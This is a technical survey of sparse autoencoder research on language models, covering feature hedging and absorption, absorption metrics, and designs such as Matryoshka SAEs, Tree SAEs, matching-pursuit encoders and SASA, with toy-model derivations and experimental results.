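The researcher chooses how many features are active in a toy model, but nobody knows this number for a language model, and a single number may not describe it well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some latents appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more blended, which suggests that the same L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, performed much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

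The most secure conclusion is that low reconstruction error does not imply a correct dictionary, since the toy models provide several counterexamples. Blending in real SAEs is also well supported, because the direction in which SAEs change as they grow is hard to explain otherwise. How much blending a typical latent contains is much less certain. This depends on how many features the model has and how strongly they are correlated, and *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges uncertainty about how to set either realistically.

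Trained SAEs may also fail to reach the solutions that these derivations show minimize the loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features to find where correct recovery gives way to merged latents. None of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary or merged the features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents were typically far from any true feature, and they used about ten times as many active latents as the data required.

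The blog post on hedging proposes reducing this blending with "snap loss", which starts as squared error and later switches to the unsquared length of the error. Snap loss removed the blending in all the one-latent examples. It failed in a larger toy model once the correlated features became more frequent, and in another where the parent never occurred without a child. In SAEs trained on a language model, it made no clear difference to reconstruction or to several benchmark scores. Real SAEs contain either too much blending for snap loss to work or too little for the benchmarks to detect.

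Raising L0 to reduce blending may also make rare latents respond less consistently. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether latents remained active when text was rephrased without changing its meaning. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the share of rare latents that remained active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. A fourfold increase in width made almost no difference. With a larger $k$, more latents had scores close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording could push them below it. Some rare latents respond to wording and should change with it, but that does not explain why the losses grew with $k$. Huang and colleagues did not measure blending, so these results do not show that a low L0 gives more accurate latents. Still, someone who raises L0 to separate correlated concepts should also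 check whether rare latents respond consistently to rephrased text.

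## How child features take over their parent's activity

Hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents, but absorption can occur even when it has one for every feature. The child's latent includes the parent's direction as well as its own, and the parent's latent does not activate when the child's does.

### Why the merged code costs less

Let the parent and child have perpendicular directions $w_p$ and $w_c$ of unit length, and let each have strength 1 when present. The parent occurs on 25% of inputs. The child occurs on 5%, always with the parent. As with "short" and "starts with S", one latent along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct an input with both features at an L1 cost of $\sqrt{2}$, compared with 2 for separate latents. The following encoder and decoder do this without biases:

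| Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Value, parent alone | Value, both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $w_p - w_c$ | $w_p$ | 1 | 0 |
| Child's | $\sqrt{2}\,w_c$ | $(w_p + w_c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | $\sqrt{2}$ |

This dictionary reconstructs every input exactly, as one with separate latents would. Its merged code lowers the average L1 penalty per input from 0.30 to 0.27 and the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25.

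The parent's latent has perfect precision, because it never fires without the parent. Its recall is 80%, because it fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent. The gap is hard to notice because the latent's decoder direction is exactly the parent's, and every example that activates it contains the parent.

In *A is for Absorption* (posted in 2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with four latents on data containing a parent and child feature with these frequencies and two unrelated features. The SAE learned the merged code for the parent and child and learned the unrelated features correctly. When all four features were independent, it recovered them all.

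In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows more generally that in an optimal L1 dictionary, no latent can be active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. Suppose a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does. Training can then subtract some of the "labrador" value from the "dog" latent without making it negative, and add the missing part of the dog direction to the "labrador" decoder. The dictionary is therefore unstable until absorption makes the latents mutually exclusive, with one representing "labrador" and the other "dog, but not labrador".

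Dorrell tested the condition on about 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs. This is weak support, because two perpendicular latents pass if the child's latent fires alone on even one token. Dorrell did find violations after running the same SAE on text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for words like "as" did.

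The theory assumes an ideal encoder. Real training may not reach the optimum, but it may still end in absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that hierarchies produce absorption at partial minima, where changing the encoder or decoder alone does not lower the loss.

### Gradual suppression and complete silence

Absorption can also be partial. Suppose the child's decoder direction contains $\delta$ parts of the parent for each part of the child, and the parent's encoder subtracts $\delta$ times the child. With unit-length decoder directions, the L1 cost of an input with both features is

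$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

where the first term is the value of the parent's latent and the second is that of the child's. The cost falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so every small step toward absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result, but they let the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent, which lowers the cost all the way to 1. Fixing the length reduces the saving without reversing it.

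A penalty on the number of active latents works differently, since the count stays at two until the parent's latent is zero. In a TopK SAE, the effect comes from reconstruction error. When an input has both features but the parent's latent is not among the top k, the squared error is $(1-\delta)^2$, which shrinks as the child's direction includes more of the parent's.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features with an L0 of 2. Coding every feature separately would have required 2.14 active latents on average, while absorption required 1.90. The experiment shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but it does not show whether absorption would occur if the SAE could use enough active latents to code every feature separately.

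In another of their toy models, the parent's strength varied slightly. The child's latent can add the two features only in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent supplied the rest of the parent feature. When both features had strength 1, the parent's latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1. When the parent's strength fell to 0.9, the value fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was 0. These values fit the formula with $\delta = 0.78$, where the parent's latent equals the amount by which the parent's strength exceeds 0.78, or 0 if it doesn't.

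Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. On those inputs, the child's latent wrongly adds some of the parent's direction. This error grows with $\delta^2$, while the reduction in the L1 penalty on inputs with both features is roughly proportional to $\delta$, so a small amount of absorption still lowers the loss. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 on inputs with both features.

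A silent latent may also have had a positive score before the encoder's final step. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined latents for the first letters of tokens in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents. They looked at tokens on which a more specific latent fired and the letter's latent did not. With $k = 20$, the letter's latent had a positive score on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent, but 20 other latents scored higher. It usually ranked well below the cutoff. With $k$ of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

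### The token "short"

First letters make a convenient test because anyone can label them without error and language models can usually report them. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few examples of words and their first letters, followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word's token, then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, the SAEs Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models.

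Each letter was matched to the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the direction of that letter's probe. There was usually one obvious candidate, or at most a few, but no SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

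The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But on "short", latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually did, so it added a similar amount of the probe direction. The probe direction accounts for only about 1.4% (0.12²) of the squared length of latent 1085's direction, so a person who inspected the latent would probably see only the word "short".

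Chanin and colleagues then ablated each active latent and measured the change in the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for it) minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. Latent 1085 therefore affected the answer through the part of it that pointed toward "starts with S", not through the rest of its representation of "short".

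Researchers also tried to change the letter the model reported by switching off the main latent for the correct letter and switching on the main latent for another. This changed the answer completely for some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing, but they did not check whether it was the cause.

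### Feature splitting

A broad latent can also have low recall because several narrower latents split its concept. In a layer-0 SAE, for example, latent 7112 responded to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to those that start with an uppercase "L". Together they detected all L-words, and the division is easy for a person to describe.

Chanin and colleagues measured this feature splitting with $k$-sparse probes. They ranked the latents by their weights in an L1 probe and increased $k$ one at a time, up to 15. If an additional latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter L, F1 rose by about 0.08 when $k$ went from 1 to 2 and by less than 0.01 at each later step. For N, every step added less than 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 gave similar results. Splitting was more common in SAEs with a low L0.

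This test separates splitting from absorption mainly by the share of words a latent fires on. A latent that fires on only 1% of S-words can raise recall by at most one percentage point, so it cannot pass the threshold, even if it responds to a clear category. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one resulting category is "none of the others". In practice, a few latents can together recover a split concept, while an absorbed concept may have many small exceptions.

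Those exceptions can be numerous. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter. It took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most of the absorbing latents responded to a word or word stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

### Measuring absorption

The metric of Chanin and colleagues builds on the splitting test. For each letter, they first identify the main latent or the latents that split the concept. They then collect the tokens on which all of these are silent but the linear probe is correct, sampling 200 if there are more. For each token, they estimate the effect of ablating every latent. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

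- Its cosine with the probe direction is above 0.025.
- Its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.

For a given letter, the absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and judged that any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well.

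They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and those with a lower L0. A wider dictionary has more room for latents that respond to single words, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of replacing two active latents with one. The Gemma Scope SAEs they tested had at most about 65,000 latents, so the trend with width may not continue in much larger dictionaries.

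The metric probably undercounts absorption. It excludes a token if two latents share the parent's direction equally, because neither clearly exceeds the other. It also excludes any token on which the main latent fires at all, so in the toy model with varying strengths, it would miss inputs on which the parent's latent had fallen from 1 to 0.22.

Chanin and colleagues' absorption metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model's attention copies the first letter from the word's token to the position where the model will give its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's token in later layers has almost no effect on the answer, even if the latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in those layers, but the metric cannot confirm it.

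An alternative measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction $p$, as a share of the activation's own reading:

$$\frac{z_j\,(d_j \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

Here $z_j$ is the latent's value and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used this approach to score every layer and to include partial absorption and absorption by several latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used this benchmark with a partial score that counts up to three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1. For full absorption, it required that the main latents be inactive and that one other latent supply at least 40% of the reading. These scores are faster to compute and apply more widely, but they do not show that the model uses the direction.

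Karvonen and colleagues confirmed that absorption falls as L0 rises. They also found that absorption increased with width in all seven designs they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues applied the 40% criterion to 36 SAEs from the same suite. The rate was 22–32% in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20–40, and at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more.

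The two studies got different results for ReLU SAEs, which are trained with an L1 penalty. These SAEs had the worst absorption scores in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, but their absorption rate never exceeded 7.8% in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' test. Only Karvonen and colleagues counted partial absorption, which may explain the difference because the L1 penalty favors gradual suppression. A low rate of full absorption does not imply good recall. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its tokens, and usually no other latent carried the letter on the remaining tokens.

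Increasing L0 does not simply repair the parent's latent either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared three TopK SAEs of the same width, treating a latent as a child of a letter if at least half of its tokens started with that letter:

| L0 | Tokens on which only a child's latent fires | Chance that the parent's latent fires when a child's does | Precision of the parent's latent | F1 of the parent's latent |
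|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, the latent that best matched a letter rarely missed that letter, but its firing no longer identified the letter because it fired on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters.

### Whether the model represents the missing parent

The SAE might represent the model accurately when latent 6510 doesn't activate on "short". The model could store the word's spelling with its other knowledge of the word, without representing "starts with S" there as a separate property.

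The probe and ablation results are both evidence against this explanation. The probe learned a single direction for S-words, and the representation of "short" has a large enough component along that direction for the probe to classify it correctly. The ablation showed that the model's answer depends on the part of latent 1085 that lies along the same direction. If the model had gotten the spelling from some other representation of "short", removing that part should have made little difference.

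This evidence comes from a prompt that asks for first letters, so it does not show that "starts with S" affects the model when "short" appears in an ordinary sentence. The size of an ablation effect also does not reliably show how much of the concept a latent represents, because the latent may add more of the probe direction than the activation contains. Zhang, Lin and colleagues list eight S-words absorbed by one latent, which contributed between 1.14 and 2.05 times the activation's entire reading. Removing twice the reading would make it negative, which could lower the model's score for S more than removing the concept alone would.

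The objection is correct for some other tokens. Letter latents often missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" or "me-", even when the probe was correct. Of 327 such misses, only seven met the criterion for absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the rest to the model's weak encoding of the first letter. For letter latents that fired on most of a letter's tokens and on many other tokens, the probe was typically correct on 97% of the letter's tokens that the latent detected but only 36% of those the latent missed. So a latent's recall alone is a poor measure of absorption.

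The parent latent may also represent a slightly different concept from its label. The latent that best covered the letter B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and most letter latents seemed to represent roughly "this letter is near the start". In one SAE, the latent for S missed 682 S-words. A latent for the letter sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them, but only 56% of the tokens that activated it started with S, while others, such as "isStatic", contained "st" later.

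Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two of the model's concepts, not a relation between parent and child. Their evidence is that almost none of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired mainly on tokens that also activated the parent's latent. But absorption would produce that result even for a true child, because it stops the parent's latent from firing where the child's fires. They also found that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the relevant letter, which is better evidence and suggests that many cases involve concepts that merely overlap. "Short" is still a strict child of "starts with S", since every variant of the word begins with that letter.

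### When one parent latent replaces several children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for cases where the parent's latent fires and a reader misses the children. This is nearly the opposite of the "short" example, where the child's latent fires and a reader misses the parent. "Parent coding" is a clearer name for the *HiPACE* case.

They assume that each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction and $r_i$ is what distinguishes the child. All of these components are perpendicular and of unit length, so a small $\alpha$ means that the children are similar. If $k$ children are active, the activation is

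$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. Using one latent per child leaves no error and costs $\lambda k$. A single latent for $v$ with a value of $k$ costs $\lambda$ but omits the $k$ distinguishing components, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. Parent coding is therefore at least as cheap when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, or

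$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.31 for five, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. With only one active child, parent coding is never better, because it saves no latents and adds an error. Absorption of the "short" kind needs only one active child, so the boundary does not predict it.

The boundary comes from comparing only these two strategies. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues show that combining the parent's latent with latents for some of the distinguishing components never beats both strategies. But they do not consider using only some of the children's latents at higher values. When two children are active and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the parent's latent leaves an error of 0.5. Either child's latent alone, with a value of 1.8 instead of 1, leaves an error of only 0.45. For two active children,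 a single child's latent beats the parent's at any $\alpha$, so the formula does not give the point where parent coding becomes the best choice.

On artificial data, the strategy with the lower loss switched within about 5% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. This check only calculated the losses of the same two strategies, so it tested the averaging over different values of $k$, not what an SAE would learn. Of 16 trained TopK SAEs, 12 came within one step of the predicted sparsity setting. The other four, all with 16 possible children, kept a latent for the parent alongside those for the children.

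For a real model, they used Pythia-160M, with word families such as types of fruit taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated $\alpha^2$ for each family and used the number of words in the family in place of $k$. This substitution is questionable, because a token such as "apple" usually names only one fruit.

The theory predicted that families with a higher predicted boundary would share a single top latent less often. The test, which was set in advance, required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. The positive result was traced to family size, because in a small family one latent is more likely to rank first for most members by chance. After correction for family size, the correlation was close to zero, which still did not support the theory.

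They then developed another measure that compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction and its individual members. With family size held constant, the measure's correlation with the predicted boundary was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They fixed the method before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not show these correlations.

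The replication makes it unlikely that the pattern arose from trying many measures on one dataset. But the correlations do not test the factor $k/(k-1)$, because the predicted boundary depends only on $\alpha^2$ when family size is constant. They show that SAEs represent the shared direction relatively well when the members of a family are similar.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also added family directions to the model's activations at layer 6. The parent's direction raised the score of the correct category by 0.052 relative to the alternatives, while random directions had almost no effect. The children's directions raised it by the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that the family's directions can affect the output, but it does not identify a parent latent as the cause.

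## Dictionary designs that keep parents and children separate

Absorption lets a dictionary use one fewer active latent without worsening reconstruction. Newer designs are meant to remove this incentive by changing the loss, the rules about which latents may fire together, the encoder, or the unit that the sparsity limit counts.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. A Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order and has a set $\mathcal{M}$ of cutoffs, the last of which is the full width. The loss adds up one reconstruction error for each cutoff:

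$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{dec} - \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j \Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is an extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The encoder computes each latent's value only once, so an early latent has the same value in every reconstruction. Early latents affect every reconstruction error, which favors common, general concepts in those positions, while later latents can specialize.

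The parent and child in the earlier absorption example occur on 25% and 5% of inputs. The inner level contains only the parent's latent, and the full dictionary contains both latents.

| Parent's latent | Error of the inner level | Error of the full dictionary | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.050 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Silent when the child is present (absorption) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.25 |
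| Tilted 13° toward the child (hedging) | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.30 |

Absorption still reduces the number of active latents, but when the parent and child are both present, it doubles the error of the inner level, which then misses the parent's direction as well as the child's. A standard SAE has no inner level, so it gets this reduction without the added error.

This protection requires a cutoff between the parent's latent and the child's. If both are among the first 2,048 latents and the first cutoff is at 2,048, every reconstruction includes both, and the incentive for absorption is the same as in a standard SAE. In a toy model, Bussmann and colleagues avoided this by drawing new cutoffs at random for each batch. The data came from a tree of features in which children occurred only with their parents. In a standard SAE with the correct number of latents, the parents' latents stopped firing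 when the children's fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents kept firing, and each latent matched one feature with only small traces of others.

They found the same contrast in a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its general latent for female words still fired on both.

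For Gemma-2-2B, fixed cutoffs worked slightly better than random ones, so Bussmann and colleagues used five fixed cutoffs, from 2,048 to 65,536. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Its latents also shared less information. A second, smaller SAE trained on the decoder directions explained 42% of their variance for the Matryoshka SAE and 55% for the BatchTopK SAE.

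The Matryoshka SAE's drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Using three levels improved reconstruction but increased absorption, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the latents harder to interpret. On a model trained to play chess, where researchers know what the correct features should be, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

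### Trading absorption for hedging

The inner level in the example has its lowest error when the parent's latent tilts toward the child, because an inner level is in effect a narrow SAE and therefore hedges. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption at the price of more hedging. They propose giving each level its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\,\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

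where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Weights of 1 give an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and weights of 0 for all the inner levels give a standard SAE.

In the example, let the full dictionary have weight 1 and the inner level weight $\beta$. If the two latents are perpendicular and have tied weights, the tilt with the lowest total error satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{0.5\,\beta}{1+\beta}$$

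The tilt is 13° if only the inner level matters, 7° at equal weights and 3° at $\beta = 0.25$. But lowering the inner level's weight also reduces the penalty for absorption, since that level's extra error of 0.05 counts for less. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can cancel at the right weight.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on a parent that occurred on 25% of inputs and three children that each accompanied it 15% of the time. The inner level contained a single latent. The SAE showed absorption with $\beta = 0$ and hedging when only the inner loss could train that latent. With $\beta = 0.25$, the SAE learned the features almost perfectly.

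They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inward. SAEs with a factor of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation. The last of these removes the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse. Absorption stayed low. The exception was spurious correlation removal, where scores were better at higher factors. This test removes the latents for an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a classifier of professions trained on biased data. Chanin and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the two removal tests should measure the same thing.

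Bussmann and colleagues had also tried lower weights for the inner levels and decided against them. They weighted each level in proportion to the number of latents it added, which gives the innermost of their usual five levels about one-seventeenth of the weight of the outermost. This is a much larger reduction than the one that worked for Chanin and colleagues. Bussmann and colleagues also based their decision on absorption and spurious correlation removal, neither of which would show a benefit from less hedging if the later results are right.

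No single set of weights can balance every pair of concepts. For a more common child, the 0.5 in the formula above would be larger, and the inner level would need a lower weight to keep the same tilt. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but they have not tested this.

### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but does not identify which latent is the child of which. Researchers usually infer this afterward from activation coverage, the share of a latent's activations on which a proposed parent is also active:

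$$\frac{\#\{x : z_p > 0 \text{ and } z_c > 0\}}{\#\{x : z_c > 0\}}$$

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that high coverage can link unrelated concepts. In one of their dictionaries, latent 1343 responded to expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Of the three other latents that had high coverage with it, two were specialized time latents, including one for "Monday", but the third, latent 15275, fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero. Latents that are active very often cause a similar problem. One with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and had perfect coverage of many more specific latents.

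Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child's latent fires, and treat the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child concept. The score is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child concept. It was high for the two specialized time latents and much lower for the political one.

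The reconstruction condition is not sufficient either. The probe for "Monday" was more similar to a latent for numerical prefixes than to the time latent, apparently because the prefix latent fires on "Mon". But the prefix latent does not cover the uses of "Monday", so it fails the coverage condition.

A Tree SAE builds these relations into the dictionary. It divides the latents into layers and assigns each latent at most one parent, from an earlier layer. A child's latent can fire only if its parent's latent does, which ensures full coverage and makes complete absorption impossible between an assigned parent and child. Absorption can still occur between other latents. For example, a latent for "short" with no assigned parent could still keep the latent for "starts with S" from firing. And if a parent's latent fails to fire when it should, none of its descendants can fire either.

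For the reconstruction condition, the Tree SAE uses a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE, with one reconstruction error for each layer. If a child's latent reconstructs its concept perfectly and its assigned parent contributes nothing, the standard loss is zero but the nested loss is not, because the first layer misses the concept. Cao and colleagues prove that the nested loss discourages such unrelated parents. But their proof considers only inputs that contain the child, and on those inputs the loss is lowest when the parent's latent represents the child concept by itself. The same pressure causes hedging in Matryoshka SAEs, and they did not measure how far it distorts the parents.

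In SAEs with about 24,000 latents trained on GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and much less than TopK SAEs, while reconstructing activations better than both. Tree SAEs also contained more pairs in which both latents were among the five most similar to the child's probe. This result is less surprising than the others, because the Tree SAE is the only one of these designs built to satisfy the two conditions.

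The main drawback is dead latents, which never fire because their parents rarely do. During training, Cao and colleagues periodically move dead latents to parents with larger accumulated errors. In one comparison, this reduced the share of dead latents to nearly zero, from 8% in one layer. They still report more dead latents than in other designs, and some assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition.

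### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Standard encoders score all latents at once, so several latents with similar directions may fire in response to the same part of an activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the encoder with matching pursuit, the greedy method from sparse regression. The remainder starts as the activation minus the bias, $r^{(0)} = x - b$. Each step selects the latent $j$ whose decoder direction has the largest product with the remainder, uses that product as the latent's value, and subtracts its contribution:

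$$r^{(t)} = r^{(t-1)} - (d_j \cdot r^{(t-1)})\,d_j$$

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just selected. The remaining error can therefore only fall or stay the same.

Suppose the directions of latents A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the direction of latent C is perpendicular to both, and the encoder can select two latents. A one-step encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the whole activation.

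| Activation | First scores (A, B, C) | One-step choice | Scores of B and C after subtracting A | Matching pursuit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_A + 0.5\,d_C$ | 1, 0.8, 0.5 | A and B | 0, 0.5 | A and C |
| $d_A + d_B + 0.5\,d_C$ | 1.8, 1.8, 0.5 | A and B | 0.36, 0.5 | A and C |

On the first activation, B scores well only because it resembles A. Subtracting A removes that score, and matching pursuit correctly selects C. On the second, B is present and as strong as A. The two tie for the first choice, and the table shows the case where A is selected. Subtracting A then removes most of B's score, so matching pursuit selects the weaker C instead. A trained one-step encoder has separate weights and could learn to correct for one overlap like this, but not for every overlap in a dictionary with more latents than dimensions.

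Matching pursuit does not prevent absorption. Suppose a dictionary contains a latent for $w_S$ and a merged latent along $w_S + w_{short}$. On "short", the merged latent scores 1.41 and the $w_S$ latent scores 1, so matching pursuit selects the merged latent first. This leaves no residual, so the $w_S$ latent is not selected.

Costa and colleagues tested the design mainly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, so their results are evidence about vision. With ten active latents and a dictionary of 1,000, the first latents selected tended to look like whole digits and later ones like pen strokes. The dictionary contained more overlapping directions than those of other SAEs, but the latents selected for any one image overlapped less. Reconstruction was better at every sparsity level they tried, and it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while reconstruction with the other designs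 leveled off.

The results from language models are less favorable. In Cao and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best, but they had considerably more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, and their latents were harder to interpret. This may be because a selected child leaves little for its parent to explain, as in the "short" example. Encoding also takes longer, because each selected latent requires another search through the whole dictionary.

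### Groups of directions

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes SASA, a design for concepts that need more than one direction, such as days of the week arranged on a circle. A standard SAE can represent a point on the circle with two perpendicular latents, but a dedicated latent for that point has a lower L1 penalty, just as a merged latent does for "short". This holds all around the circle, so the dictionary tends to fill up with narrow latents for neighboring points.

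In SASA, each latent is a group of $r$ directions. The encoder computes a list of $r$ numbers for each group, $p_k = E_k x$, and keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norms $\|p_k\|$. The decoder adds up their contributions $D_k p_k$. A group counts as one active unit wherever the activation lies in the span of its directions, so a dedicated latent no longer reduces the number of active units. The loss also includes the nuclear norm of each product $D_k E_k$ (the sum of its singular values), which discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. For a single multidimensional feature in isolation, the best solution under this loss provably uses one group that spans the feature exactly, if the group is large enough and the penalty is not too strong.

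That theorem does not cover a parent and child in different groups. The limit still counts active groups, so including the parent's direction in the child's group could reduce that count by one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether SASA reduces absorption.

| Model | Comparison | Mean absorption, other SAE | Mean absorption, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Existing SAE | 37.2% | 6.6% |
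| Mistral-7B | Existing SAE | 24.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | TopK SAE trained on the same data | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data | 19.2% | 4.6% |

The comparisons on the same data are the most informative, because the existing SAEs came from other researchers and differed from SASA in more than design. In these comparisons, SASA still clearly improved on TopK, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of nearly 6. SASA explained slightly less of the variance, 98.9% compared with 99.3%. On Mistral-7B, the existing SAE had an L0 of 285 and SASA had 80. Absorption usually falls as L0 rises, so this difference should have favored the existing SAE. None of the comparisons included a Matryoshka SAE, which is the more important alternative.

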